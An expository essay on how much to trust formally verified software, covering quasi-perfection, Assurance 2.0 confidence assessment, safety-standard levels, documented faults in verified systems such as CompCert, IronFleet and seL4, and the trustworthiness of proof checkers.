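A perfect program has to be more likely to meet the specification than an imperfect one. In the example, the limit is 0.175. An engineer could reach it by writing the specification to match whatever the program already does, which is why De Millo and colleagues wanted people to derive the specification and the program independently.

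Zhao calls this part of the thesis speculative and preliminary, and admits that assessors would struggle to give values for quantities such as $a$ and $b$. The formula therefore still requires judgement. It improves on a direct guess at the probability of perfection because the assessor has to say how likely the program and the specification are to share a mistake.

### Software that is almost perfect

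Most owners don't need a program to be perfect. A program that fails on one demand in a trillion is imperfect, but the owner of a single tank will never notice, and no realistic record of successful operation could distinguish it from a perfect one. Zhao develops a weaker requirement, *quasi-perfection*, which Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proposed in 2013. A program is quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some small number $\varepsilon$, chosen so that it will probably never fail in its whole period of use. If a reactor protection system is expected to face two demands a year for 50 years, $\varepsilon$ has to be about one in 10,000 to give it a 99 percent chance of surviving all 100.

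The two-system calculation still works with this weaker claim. Let $q$ be the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect. If it is quasi-perfect, the whole system fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, because the monitor would have to fail. If it isn't, the calculation assumes as before that the monitor fails whenever the large program does. When the assessor's beliefs about the two programs are independent,

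$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon\,(1-q) + p_A\,q.$$

With $p_A$ and $q$ both at one in 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ at one in ten million, the bound is about 1.1 in a million. It would be one in a million if $q$ were the doubt about perfection instead. But if the owner chose one in 10,000 for $\varepsilon$, as for the reactor, $\varepsilon$ would make up almost all of the bound, which would be about a hundred times higher. An $\varepsilon$ that is small enough for one program's lifetime may therefore be too large for the two-system calculation.

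The advantage of quasi-perfection also shrinks as the number of demands grows. For the million cars' three billion trips, a 99 percent chance of no failures requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most about three in a trillion. It would be extremely difficult to show that an imperfect program meets this limit, so the manufacturer would probably still have to argue that the program has no dangerous faults.

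## The case for grading confidence without a single number

Rushby's estimates for a verified monitor require an assessor to give a figure, such as one in 10,000, for the chance that a formal specification is wrong. His later work relies less on such figures. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement".

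An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Proofs, test results and maintenance records support narrower claims, which in turn support a main claim, such as "the tank will not overflow". Many researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in the main claim from confidence in the evidence. A NASA study gives good reasons to distrust the numbers these formulas produce.

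### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) examined twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others. Six used systems such as Dempster–Shafer theory, which separate disbelief in a claim from ignorance about it. One used weighted averages.

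Most of the inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples and varied them, keeping the original rules and weights where they could so that nobody could blame the results on misuse. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Two others came with no example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve had failed, which overstates the finding.

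One counterexample is an argument that lists 21 hazards and uses formal verification to show that the designers have eliminated 20 of them. With good evidence throughout, the method gives the safety claim a score of 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then cut the score of one of the 20 verification results from 0.80 to 0.05, making it almost worthless. The overall score fell only to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. The other evidence had masked the failed proof, even though one uncontrolled hazard can be enough to cause an accident. When they next merged 19 of the well-handled hazards into one, the overall score dropped to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

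In another method, raising confidence in the hazard list's completeness from 0.1 to 99.9 percent raised confidence in safety only from 86 to 90 percent. A third method could give its highest score to a hazard list even if two incompetent engineers had produced it, one compiling it and the other checking it. Its questionnaire covered whether the checker was independent and whether there was information about the engineers' competence, but not whether they were competent.

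Averaging is especially unsuitable for proofs. In one of the twelve methods, confidence in a computation is the average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. With equal weights, a flawless proof of a specification known to be wrong would score 50 percent, although it gives no reason to trust the tank.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was "no plausible justification" for relying on these methods when deciding which critical systems to deploy. They did not claim that the underlying theories of probability were wrong, and they accepted that a method with occasional absurd results might still do better on average than the alternatives. But they said its supporters would have to show this with experiments or historical records. Without such evidence, a precise figure may attract more trust than a verbal judgement based on the same guesses.

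### Taking the tank through Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby require the justification for a safety claim to be *indefeasible*, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard falls short of certainty, because doubts can remain if the team has identified them and is confident that they don't matter. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how to assess a case from positive and negative perspectives and review the remaining doubts.

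The positive perspective concerns whether the argument works as a logical proof. For the tank, the main claim is that the water stays below the rim. The supporting claims are that the program commands the valve to close above 90 percent, and that the sensor, cycle time, valve and inflow stay within the limits assumed earlier. Together these must entail the main claim, which they do only if water cannot enter in any other way. Bloomfield and Rushby would record that condition as a *side-claim*, a condition for the step to be valid. If rain can get in, the owner has to add a claim about rain. Bloomfield and Rushby reject steps whose premises merely "strongly suggest" the conclusion, because the gap may hide a safety flaw.

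The theorem about the program supports two claims in the case. The first is that people observed the proof checker accept a proof of a certain formula about a certain model. The second, which the owner needs, is that the installed controller commands the valve to close whenever the reading is above 90. Moving from the first claim to the second requires side-claims that settle the earlier doubts about formalisation, coverage and tools.

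Assessors then judge how much the evidence supports the second claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several measures, including one they credit to Keynes:

$$\log_{10} \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{claim})}.$$

If an assessor's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". In the earlier example, an accepted proof raised the chance that the tank's design was safe from 0.8 to about 0.994. This measure gives only 0.09 because the assessor was already fairly confident, while Good's weight of evidence gives 1.6. Using both measures forces the assessor to consider how easily an unsafe design could have obtained an accepted proof. Assessors may also answer in words, such as "very confident" or "surprised".

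From the negative perspective, reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. Suppose a reviewer objects that an ageing valve may take 12 seconds to close instead of 5. Until someone investigates, the claim about the valve and the main claim that depends on it both count as unsupported, however good the proof is. Neither counts as false, because an objection can undermine the argument for a claim without showing that the claim is wrong.

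Maintenance records show that the reviewer is right, so the owner has to change the system or the argument. The owner lowers the program's limit from 90 to 85 percent, and the engineer proves the new theorem. With the same sensor error, cycle time and inflow as before, the highest possible level is now

$$85 + 2 + 1 \times (0.1 + 12) = 99.1 \text{ percent},$$

which is just below the rim. The objection stays in the file with this answer, so that later reviewers can see that someone has dealt with it.

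Another reviewer raises the familiar problem of a valve that never opens. The engineer answers with a second short proof that this program opens the valve whenever the reading is 85 or below.

The team must also assess any doubts that it cannot remove or decides to accept. For each one, it considers how likely it is that accepting the doubt is a mistake and the worst possible consequences, then compares the resulting risk with a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt significant if its risk alone exceeds the threshold, minor if only the combined risk of many such doubts might exceed it, and negligible if even many such doubts together would not matter. A group of minor doubts is manageable if their total risk stays below the threshold.

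Suppose the regulator allows an overflow on only one in 10,000 of the occasions when the water rises. If the sensor cable is loose on one in 2,000 of those occasions, the doubt about the cable is significant. The owner can't accept it and might install a second sensor. The chance that a cosmic ray changes a value in the controller's memory might be negligible.

The regulator gets an argument, a list of objections with their answers, and a short list of accepted risks. These are more useful than a probability of 0.006 because they show that the valve and the cable were the weak points.

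Simply counting the objections a team has answered would lose this advantage. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a scheme called Baconian probability, which reports how many objections, or "defeaters", have been resolved, such as "3 out of 4". Graydon points out in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that this means little unless readers know what the four defeaters were, or how thoroughly people searched for others.

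Assurance 2.0 also depends on how well people search. Before anyone discovered row-hammer attacks, a careful team could have wrongly decided that no credible information would overturn its assumption about computer memory. Reviewers can also miss flaws that are already there. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, wondered whether a human reviewer would notice a slight change that made a sound safety case unsound. He wrote a small safety case in a formal language and had a proof assistant check its logic. The proof assistant could list the judgements the conclusion depended on, such as whether the hazard list was complete, but people still had to make them.

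### The role left for probabilities

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only for arguments that have already passed the logical review. They use the results to find weak branches, compare arguments, and decide how much effort to spend on less critical systems. Both words and numbers can mislead. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recall that American officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also recall that managers relied on overconfident risk figures before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, despite engineers' serious concerns about its seals in cold weather.

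Their original method allowed either multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim or adding up the doubts. Adding the doubts gives a conservative bound, such as the earlier limit of 3.5 percent for the tank, and prevents masking. If confidence in one of 21 necessary claims is 5 percent, the method cannot guarantee more than 5 percent for the conclusion, however strong the other 20 are.

The bound is often too pessimistic to be useful. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) considered a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim depended on detecting new cyberattacks, revising the safety case and taking the system offline, and they put their confidence in these steps at 48, 81 and 56 percent. The doubts add up to 115 percent, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. Multiplying the three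 confidence figures gives 22 percent, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider exactly right here because each figure already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

The sum of the doubts also depends on how an analyst divides the hazards. Splitting one hazard with a 1 percent doubt into ten, each with a 1 percent doubt, raises the total to 10 percent. Deleting a claim and its evidence increases the calculated confidence, though the argument may then fail the logical review. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use.

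In the new method, the formula depends on how the claims support the conclusion. An example applies the method to three claims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
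| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Take the average | 0.85 |
| They remove the same doubts, and the strongest covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| They remove the same doubts in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three inputs leave a remaining doubt of between 0.3 percent and 45 percent, a factor of 150, depending on the formula. Assessors therefore have to justify their choice of formula as carefully as the figures they put into it.

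Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that the new method avoids their counterexamples. It multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, so an almost worthless hazard list gives almost no confidence in safety. But the method still uses averages when each claim covers a separate hazard. If 19 claims are at 95 percent and one is at 5 percent, the average is still 90.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers would already have rejected the argument, because nobody could judge the weak claim to be true.

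The protection in this case comes from the reviewers, not the formula. If their confidence in the weak claim were 60 percent instead of 5, they might let it through, and the average would be 93 percent. A reader could still spot the problem from the figures for each claim, which is a good reason to publish them all instead of only the overall figure. The inputs are also expert judgements, and no formula can correct them if the experts are overconfident.

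Other recent work reports belief, disbelief and uncertainty as three separate numbers for each claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) varies a single assumption from full belief to total disbelief and tracks the effect on the main claim. This could show the tank's owner how much depends on the valve. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the approach to systems already in operation. Both papers build on subjective logic. Graydon and Holloway found a counterexample to an earlier method that used it, so the new methods need similar tests.

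### Levels in safety standards

Safety standards avoid a single probability by sorting systems into levels and requiring more work at the higher ones. DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, use lettered levels, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The table combines the DO-178B counts from Rushby's example with the DO-178C counts and failure rates from *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini). The independence figures come from a 2017 talk by Rushby.

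| Level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | DO-178C objectives requiring independence | Associated failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 71 | 33 | $10^{-9}$ |
| B | 65 | 69 | 21 | $10^{-7}$ |
| C | 57 | 62 | 8 | $10^{-5}$ |
| D | 28 | 26 | 5 | $10^{-3}$ |

No one has derived the levels' failure rates from their objectives. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby found "no clear justification" for matching such levels to probabilities of failure. The order of the levels is easier to defend. Moving from level B to level A in DO-178C adds only two objectives, but it requires independent checking for twelve more, which should catch more mistakes. These changes don't justify the hundredfold difference between the two levels' failure rates, though.

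DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs to meet some objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests. They must show that the method is sound and justify its assumptions, and they still have to run some tests on the target computer. A proof earns credit for particular objectives, but developers don't separately adjust the failure rate because of it. Two tank controllers could therefore reach the same level even if one relied on a proof covering every possible reading and the other on review and testing.

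The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. The highest, EAL7, requires a formally verified design but not a proof about the code. A product's level describes how thoroughly evaluators examined it and does not include a failure rate.

IEC 61508 does attach failure rates to its four levels. Developers must use the techniques it "highly recommends" for their level or justify leaving them out. The standard also lets them claim the next level up by combining two independent implementations at the level below. Graydon knew of no evidence that this is valid everywhere the standard applies, and separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. He also notes that ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, highly recommends control-flow and data-flow analysis for checking a software design but only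 recommends formal verification, although all three are formal analyses.

Even so, levels have a practical advantage over a case written for a single system. Rushby observes that standards contain years of shared experience and provide a solid minimum. He also reports an experienced practitioner's fear that regulators without a strong safety culture would accept almost any safety case.

### Testing an assessor's judgement

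An assessor's probabilities are *calibrated* if claims given a 90 percent probability turn out to be true about 90 percent of the time. To check this, researchers need many predictions recorded in advance and a way to find out later which were right. For example, a second team could write a specification from scratch and use it to look for errors in the original, or engineers could time the valve after a year of use.

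A hundred such claims would be enough to test moderate confidence. Suppose an assessor gives each claim a 99 percent chance of being true, but such claims are true only 95 percent of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at most one claim is false is about 4 percent, so the overconfidence would probably show. A hundred claims would be too few to support an estimated error rate of one in 10,000. Establishing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 claims without an error.

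Graydon and Holloway propose three tests of a method for calculating confidence. It should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when people apply it to different but acceptable arguments about the same system. Systems with higher scores should also have fewer accidents. The third test is the most informative, since a method that always gave "medium" would pass the first two. It is also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

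The existing data are discouraging. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed arguments on a five-point scale. When they judged the same conclusion from the same premises twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. Graydon describes a panel of twelve experts who estimated one system's failure rate and revised their answers after discussion. Three doubters gave very high rates, and the average estimates of the other nine spanned two or three orders of magnitude.

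Graydon suggests giving the same evidence to two randomly chosen groups of experts, one using a Bayesian network and the other a simple set of levels, and comparing how well the members of each group agree. He would also ask the experts how much they trusted their answers, to find out whether the calculation creates unjustified confidence.

Researchers could turn Rushby's thought experiment about altered safety cases into a real experiment. They could hide a flaw, such as a missing hazard or an overly weak specification, in half of a set of cases and see whether assessors gave those cases lower confidence. This would produce results without waiting for accidents, although planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones real teams overlook.

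## How verified systems have failed

Rushby drew on personal experience to rank the ways verification can mislead. Other researchers have since examined verified systems and published the faults they found, so his ranking can now be compared with those faults.

As the tank example showed, a fault can lie in a requirement, a specification, an assumption or a tool. It can also lie in unverified neighbouring code, such as the driver program, which fetches readings from the tank's sensor and may pass on an old one.

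### Two systematic searches

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report three years of testing on 11 compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. This works only if every program has a single correct output, so Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour in the C standard.

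"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, it reported six bugs in an unverified part that silently produced wrong programs, two that came from an incomplete description of a processor, and a handful of crashes. Testing found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation stages in about six years of processor time.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The copies must stay consistent when messages go missing or, in some designs, when a server crashes. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and built a tool that repeats and reorders network messages and makes disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they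 looked for it in the other two.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the few hundred lines of code that connect the verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. (The paper's text mentions four tool bugs at one point, but its list contains three, which matches the total of 16.) The paper reports none in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, despite a search of more than eight months.

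### Code next to the proof

One of the CompCert bugs affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The function should always return true, but the compiled version returned false. The mistake was in the *front end*, the part of a compiler that first interprets the source code, and the proof did not yet cover that part. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the verified portion.

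The bugs in the shim layers were similarly mundane. Verdi's server could only handle client requests that arrived in one piece, and it crashed when a request arrived in two. Verdi also erased the old copy of its state from disk before the new one was safely written, so a crash in between destroyed the data. Chapar's verified algorithm required a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its shim layer sent messages in a way that can lose or repeat them. After a single lost message, one server's clients might never see an update.

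Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs at all.

In May 1999, NASA let an experimental AI controller called the Remote Agent operate the Deep Space 1 probe. Within a day, the part of the software that carries out plans stopped. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had examined some of this software two years earlier, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They used model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a simplified model of a program can reach. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and found five errors.

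One error was in a task that checks for new events and goes to sleep if there are none. The task misses any event that occurs after the check but before it falls asleep. The flight failure followed the same pattern, with two tasks each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not triggered the failure. The faulty code was in a different part of the software, which engineers had written after the 1997 analysis and nobody had model-checked.

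After the failure, Havelund's group obtained the source code without being told where the error was. Within a weekend, some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they recognised the pattern, and others used a model checker to confirm the deadlock. The method could find the fault, but nobody had applied it to that code before the flight.

Ron Garret worked on the project. In *Formal Verification*, a message to a mailing list, Garret (2016) recalled the team's theory that anything built on a verified core would inherit properties such as freedom from deadlock. He came to think that the failure had refuted this theory. But a theorem about a core guarantees such properties only if it covers every program that might use the core. The 1997 analysis checked two properties for a limited number of tasks, and was meant to evaluate the technique, not to approve the Remote Agent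 for flight. The failure is strong evidence against extending a result to code it never covered, but not against the result itself.

seL4, the verified microkernel, comes in many configurations, and its proofs cover only some of them. Version 13.0.0, from seL4 (2024), fixed a crash in an unverified multicore configuration. The cause was a null pointer, one of the common programming errors that the proofs rule out in verified code. Version 14.0.0, from seL4 (2025), fixed another crash that had been in unverified configurations for Intel-type processors since version 4.0.0. Version 16.0.0, from seL4 (2026), fixed a fault that let a malicious virtual machine and its monitor, working together, run any code they liked inside the kernel. That configuration was also unverified.

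### Assumptions that turned out to be false

Verified code can also fail when the conditions it runs in differ from the model. Verdi contains a function that lists the entries a server missed while offline. Its code was generated from a verified program, but the proof did not consider how much memory the function would need. When a server returned after missing more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The recovering server could then crash the others in turn.

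CompCert's two processor bugs were harmless by comparison. Its model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The developers left the limit out because they expected the assembler, which runs next, to reject oversized numbers, and it did.

After listing the assumptions that the seL4 kernel's proofs depend on, Heiser (2026) wrote in March that verification implies "no kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". In July, seL4 version 16.0.0 fixed a crash that was present in all earlier versions and affected verified configurations for 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough authority over memory could request cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel didn't check for this, and the resulting error crashed the whole system.

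The proof had succeeded without the check because it assumes that managing the cache does not affect the kernel's behaviour. This is true if the kernel uses the cache-management functions correctly, a condition given in seL4's published list of assumptions, but in this case the kernel did not.

The same release fixed a fault in context switching, the step in which a processor stops running one program and resumes another. On some Arm configurations, including verified ones, the kernel failed to preserve one register, so a program could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The proofs also assume that context switching is correct.

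Despite its proofs, the 32-bit Arm kernel had a critical fault in its cache handling for years that could make it crash. The published list of assumptions had already named cache handling as a place where faults might remain. This partly supports the developers' argument that sceptics can use such a list to see where to look, although the fault still survived through every earlier version.

### Specifications that demand too little

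When a client of a distributed system gets no reply, it usually sends its request again. The servers should then recognise the repeat and carry out the request only once, or a customer might pay twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the detection of repeats, the program still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not consider it a bug. They said they already knew about it, and that their definition of correct behaviour did not require each request to be carried out exactly once. Whether the specification or the reader's expectations are at fault, a bank that relied on the proof would have the same problem.

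The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. It should have checked that anyone who can see a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. Instead, it checked the post a second time, so the check could never fail.

A missing condition also led to an attack on Wi-Fi. In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues published a proof about the procedure by which devices agree on an encryption key under the WPA2 standard. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to attack that procedure. WPA2 numbers the packets it encrypts, and the encryption is safe only if a device never uses the same number twice with the same key. An attacker could block the last message of the procedure to make the access point repeat an earlier one. Many devices then installed the same key again and restarted their numbering, which let the attacker decrypt some of their traffic. The proof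 established that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is, and both remained true during the attack. The theorem had no condition about how often a device may install a key, so checking the proof by machine would not have exposed the problem.

A specification can also be too strict. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, recall a well-known example of a database of people. Every new person had to have a mother and a father already in the database, which started empty, so nobody could ever add anyone.

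Whether a verified system has bugs depends partly on whether errors in its specification count. seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in verified code since they completed the proof in 2009, which means that nobody has found the code departing from its specification. In *The SeL4 Microkernel*, an online discussion, one participant objected that the kernel had once overwritten a message it had just created, and that the proof had allowed this until the developers amended the proof. Another replied that the code had followed the specification, which was wrong. If so, the fault doesn't contradict the developers' claim, but a user would still have received the wrong message. seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the kernel has zero bugs, given the proof's assumptions, if a bug is a departure from the specification, but potentially not if a bug is anything a user would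 call one.

### Tools that report success

IronFleet's build program, NuBuild, runs the verifier and reads its messages to check whether the proof succeeded. If the underlying solver crashed, the verifier first reported that it had found no errors and then that the solver had crashed. NuBuild stopped reading after the first message, so whenever the solver crashed it would approve any program, even one containing a plainly false claim.

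Fonseca and colleagues discovered this because of a second bug, in which IronFleet's download included incompatible versions of some files and the solver crashed every time. In the third tool bug, the verifier reported that the files had passed when a user interrupted verification halfway through.

All three bugs lay outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. They were in how other programs started the solver or interpreted its answer, so a small, trustworthy kernel would not have prevented them. A simple precaution is to run a false theorem through the whole chain of tools from time to time and check that it is rejected. None of the faults described here came from a soundness bug inside a proof checker, which is a separate problem.

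### What the record says about Rushby's ranking

The table groups these faults by location. It omits the disputed seL4 fault and CompCert's crashes, whose location Yang and colleagues do not give.

| System | Specification | Assumption | Neighbouring code | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Remote Agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| WPA2 key agreement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
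| seL4 (five security fixes, 2024–2026) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 20 | 3 |

Rushby ranked incorrect formalisation first, incomplete coverage second and unsound tools a distant third. Of the 31 faults here, 20 were in code that the proof did not cover, three were in specifications, three were in tools and five were false assumptions. A false assumption, such as a processor model that omits a limit, is arguably a mistake of formalisation. Counting all five that way would give formalisation eight faults, compared with three for tools.

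The search method also affects the totals. Random testing is good at finding crashes, and most of the shim bugs caused crashes. A weak specification causes no visible trouble until someone writes a program that takes advantage of it, so the table probably understates such faults. Fonseca and colleagues also excluded the verifiers from their study, so their results provide little evidence about how often a verifier's core is wrong. None of these researchers set out to study mismatches between the systems' requirements and their users' needs, which Rushby considered the main source of failure.

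Rushby's ranking may still be right for the small monitors he had in mind, which need little surrounding code. For larger systems, past failures suggest that an assessor should begin with the code around the proof. There is too little evidence to rank specifications against tools with any confidence, and none that invalid proofs are a common cause of failure.

### Verified and unverified systems compared

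The fairest comparison comes from Csmith, because Yang and colleagues used it on both verified and unverified compilers. They reported 79 bugs in GCC, at least 49 of them in its *middle end*, where most optimisation takes place, and 202 in LLVM, at least 75 of them in the middle end. They found none in the middle end of CompCert, the verified compiler, which is informative because Csmith concentrates on that part of a compiler. Ringer and colleagues add that engineers have used CompCert to compile flight-control software.

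CompCert's advantage over a well-tested compiler may be smaller than these totals suggest. After LLVM's developers fixed many of the reported bugs, version 2.8 produced wrong code for only about two in a million of Csmith's programs. Testing and repair had brought an unverified compiler close to CompCert's record on the same kind of test. But LLVM reached that level only after a long series of failures, and programs unlike Csmith's may still expose other bugs.

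Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in every system. They did not compare the totals with those for the verified systems, because the unverified ones were far larger, had many more users, and were too big to inspect by hand. The contrast between 12 protocol bugs and none in the verified systems is suggestive, but the two sets of systems were searched in different ways. Verdi uses the Raft protocol. *Finding bugs in raft implementations*, an article from Antithesis, which sells testing, attributes bugs in Raft-based products to the gap between a formally specified design and the code people write from it.

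seL4 allows a comparison within one project. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean 10 to 30 in seL4's roughly 10,000 verified lines. The developers know of none that violates the specification, whereas they have found defects in mature unverified configurations and in every class of unverified code. The same people wrote both, so their skill alone cannot explain the difference. The unverified features may be harder to get right, though, since they include multicore operation and virtual machines.

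In a mailing-list reply about the distributed-systems study (*Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*), Jones (2017) argued that verification should be compared with other techniques given the same resources. seL4's first correctness proof took 11 person-years, which Heiser says is no more than traditional methods require for software of similarly high assurance. However, nobody has spent 11 person-years testing an unverified copy of seL4 to see how many bugs would remain.

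### Why there is no failure rate

An assessor who wants to know how often verified systems fail needs to divide the number of failures by the number of verified systems. None of these studies provides the second number. Suppose that there are $N$ verified systems, that a share $p$ of them have a serious fault, and that $s$ is the chance that someone finds and publishes such a fault. The expected number of systems known to be faulty is

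$$K = N\,p\,s.$$

The table contains seven systems. $K$ would be 7 if there were 70 verified systems in the world, all of them were faulty, and people had discovered a tenth of the faulty ones. It would also be 7 if there were 7,000 verified systems, only 1 percent were faulty, and people had discovered a tenth of those. We cannot distinguish between these possibilities from the record.

The chance that someone will find a fault also varies widely between systems. Testers used six years of processor time on CompCert, and experts spent months on the three distributed systems, while a verified pump controller in a factory may receive no outside scrutiny. Even seL4's own release notes do not always reveal security faults. *seL4 15.0.0* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026), which announced a release in March 2026, listed no security fixes, but that release already contained all three of the security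 faults that the developers fixed in July.

Researchers found faults in all three distributed systems they examined closely. If the three were a random sample, one could say with 95 percent confidence that at least 37 percent of such systems have faults, because a lower share would produce three out of three less than 5 percent of the time. But the researchers chose prominent prototypes rather than sampling at random. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Counting only cases where verified code violated a verified property would give a very different rate, since the researchers found none in the servers' protocols.

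### A study that would supply the denominator

Researchers could create a register in which teams enter each project when a checker accepts its main proof, before anyone knows whether the system has faults. Each entry would record the specification, the assumptions, the unverified code and the intended use. Independent examiners would then draw systems from the register at random and spend the same effort examining each. To meet Jones's objection, they would also examine unverified systems that other teams had built for the same job with similar resources.

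The examiners would need to estimate how many faults they miss, which they could do if someone planted faults of each kind beforehand. If they found 15 of 20 planted faults and 6 real ones, they could estimate that the systems contained 8 real faults, provided that real faults were as easy to find as planted ones. Separate estimates for specifications and neighbouring code would show whether the present record contains few specification faults because they are rare or because they are hard to notice.

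Such a study would not have to be enormous to provide useful limits. If the examiners found no serious faults in 300 randomly chosen systems, and would have noticed three quarters of the faulty ones, they could be 95 percent confident that at most about 1.3 percent of all such systems are faulty. That limit is more than a hundred times the figure of one in 10,000 that Rushby suggested for errors of formalisation in a single monitor.

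An easier first step would be to use seL4's records. Its recent release notes list which versions each security fault affected and often whether the configuration was verified. Someone could combine this with the amount of verified and unverified code in each version to calculate a fault rate for each type of code, per thousand lines per year. The rates would describe only one unusually careful project.

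## How far to trust proof checkers and proofs written by AI

The three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found lay outside the part of a verifier that decides whether a proof is valid. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found a series of soundness bugs in that part of Lean. Such a bug can make Lean accept a proof of any statement, including that an unsafe system is safe.

### Small kernels and proof logs

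Designers of proof assistants try to prevent soundness bugs by limiting the code that can create theorems to a small kernel. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) gives the example of HOL Light, whose kernel is about 400 lines long, including three axioms and ten rules of inference. The rest of the program can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel, because the programming language offers no other way to construct one. Many logicians and computer scientists have read the kernel's code, and researchers have used HOL Light itself, with one extra axiom, to prove the kernel correct.

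A proof assistant that checks a proof of its own correctness might have a bug that makes it accept a wrong proof. Researchers therefore translated the proof for two related systems, HOL Zero and HOL4, and checked it again there. The kernel's programming language also let other code alter a piece of text after creating it, so someone could have proved one theorem and then edited it to state another. Later work fixed this problem.

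Another safeguard is a *proof log*, a record of every step that a second, unrelated program can check. Automatic solvers need one most. If a solver reports that some conditions can all hold together, it can give an example for anyone to test, but if it reports that they cannot, there is nothing to inspect. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* illustrates the remedy with four conditions on two statements, $x$ and $y$:

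1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

A log needs only two more lines to prove that no combination of true and false meets all four conditions. Line 5 is $x$, with a citation to conditions 1 and 2. If $x$ were false, condition 1 would require $y$ to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false. Line 6 is a contradiction, with a citation to line 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since $x$ is true, condition 3 requires $y$ to be true, which violates condition 4. The checker follows the citations without searching, so it can be small enough for engineers to verify.

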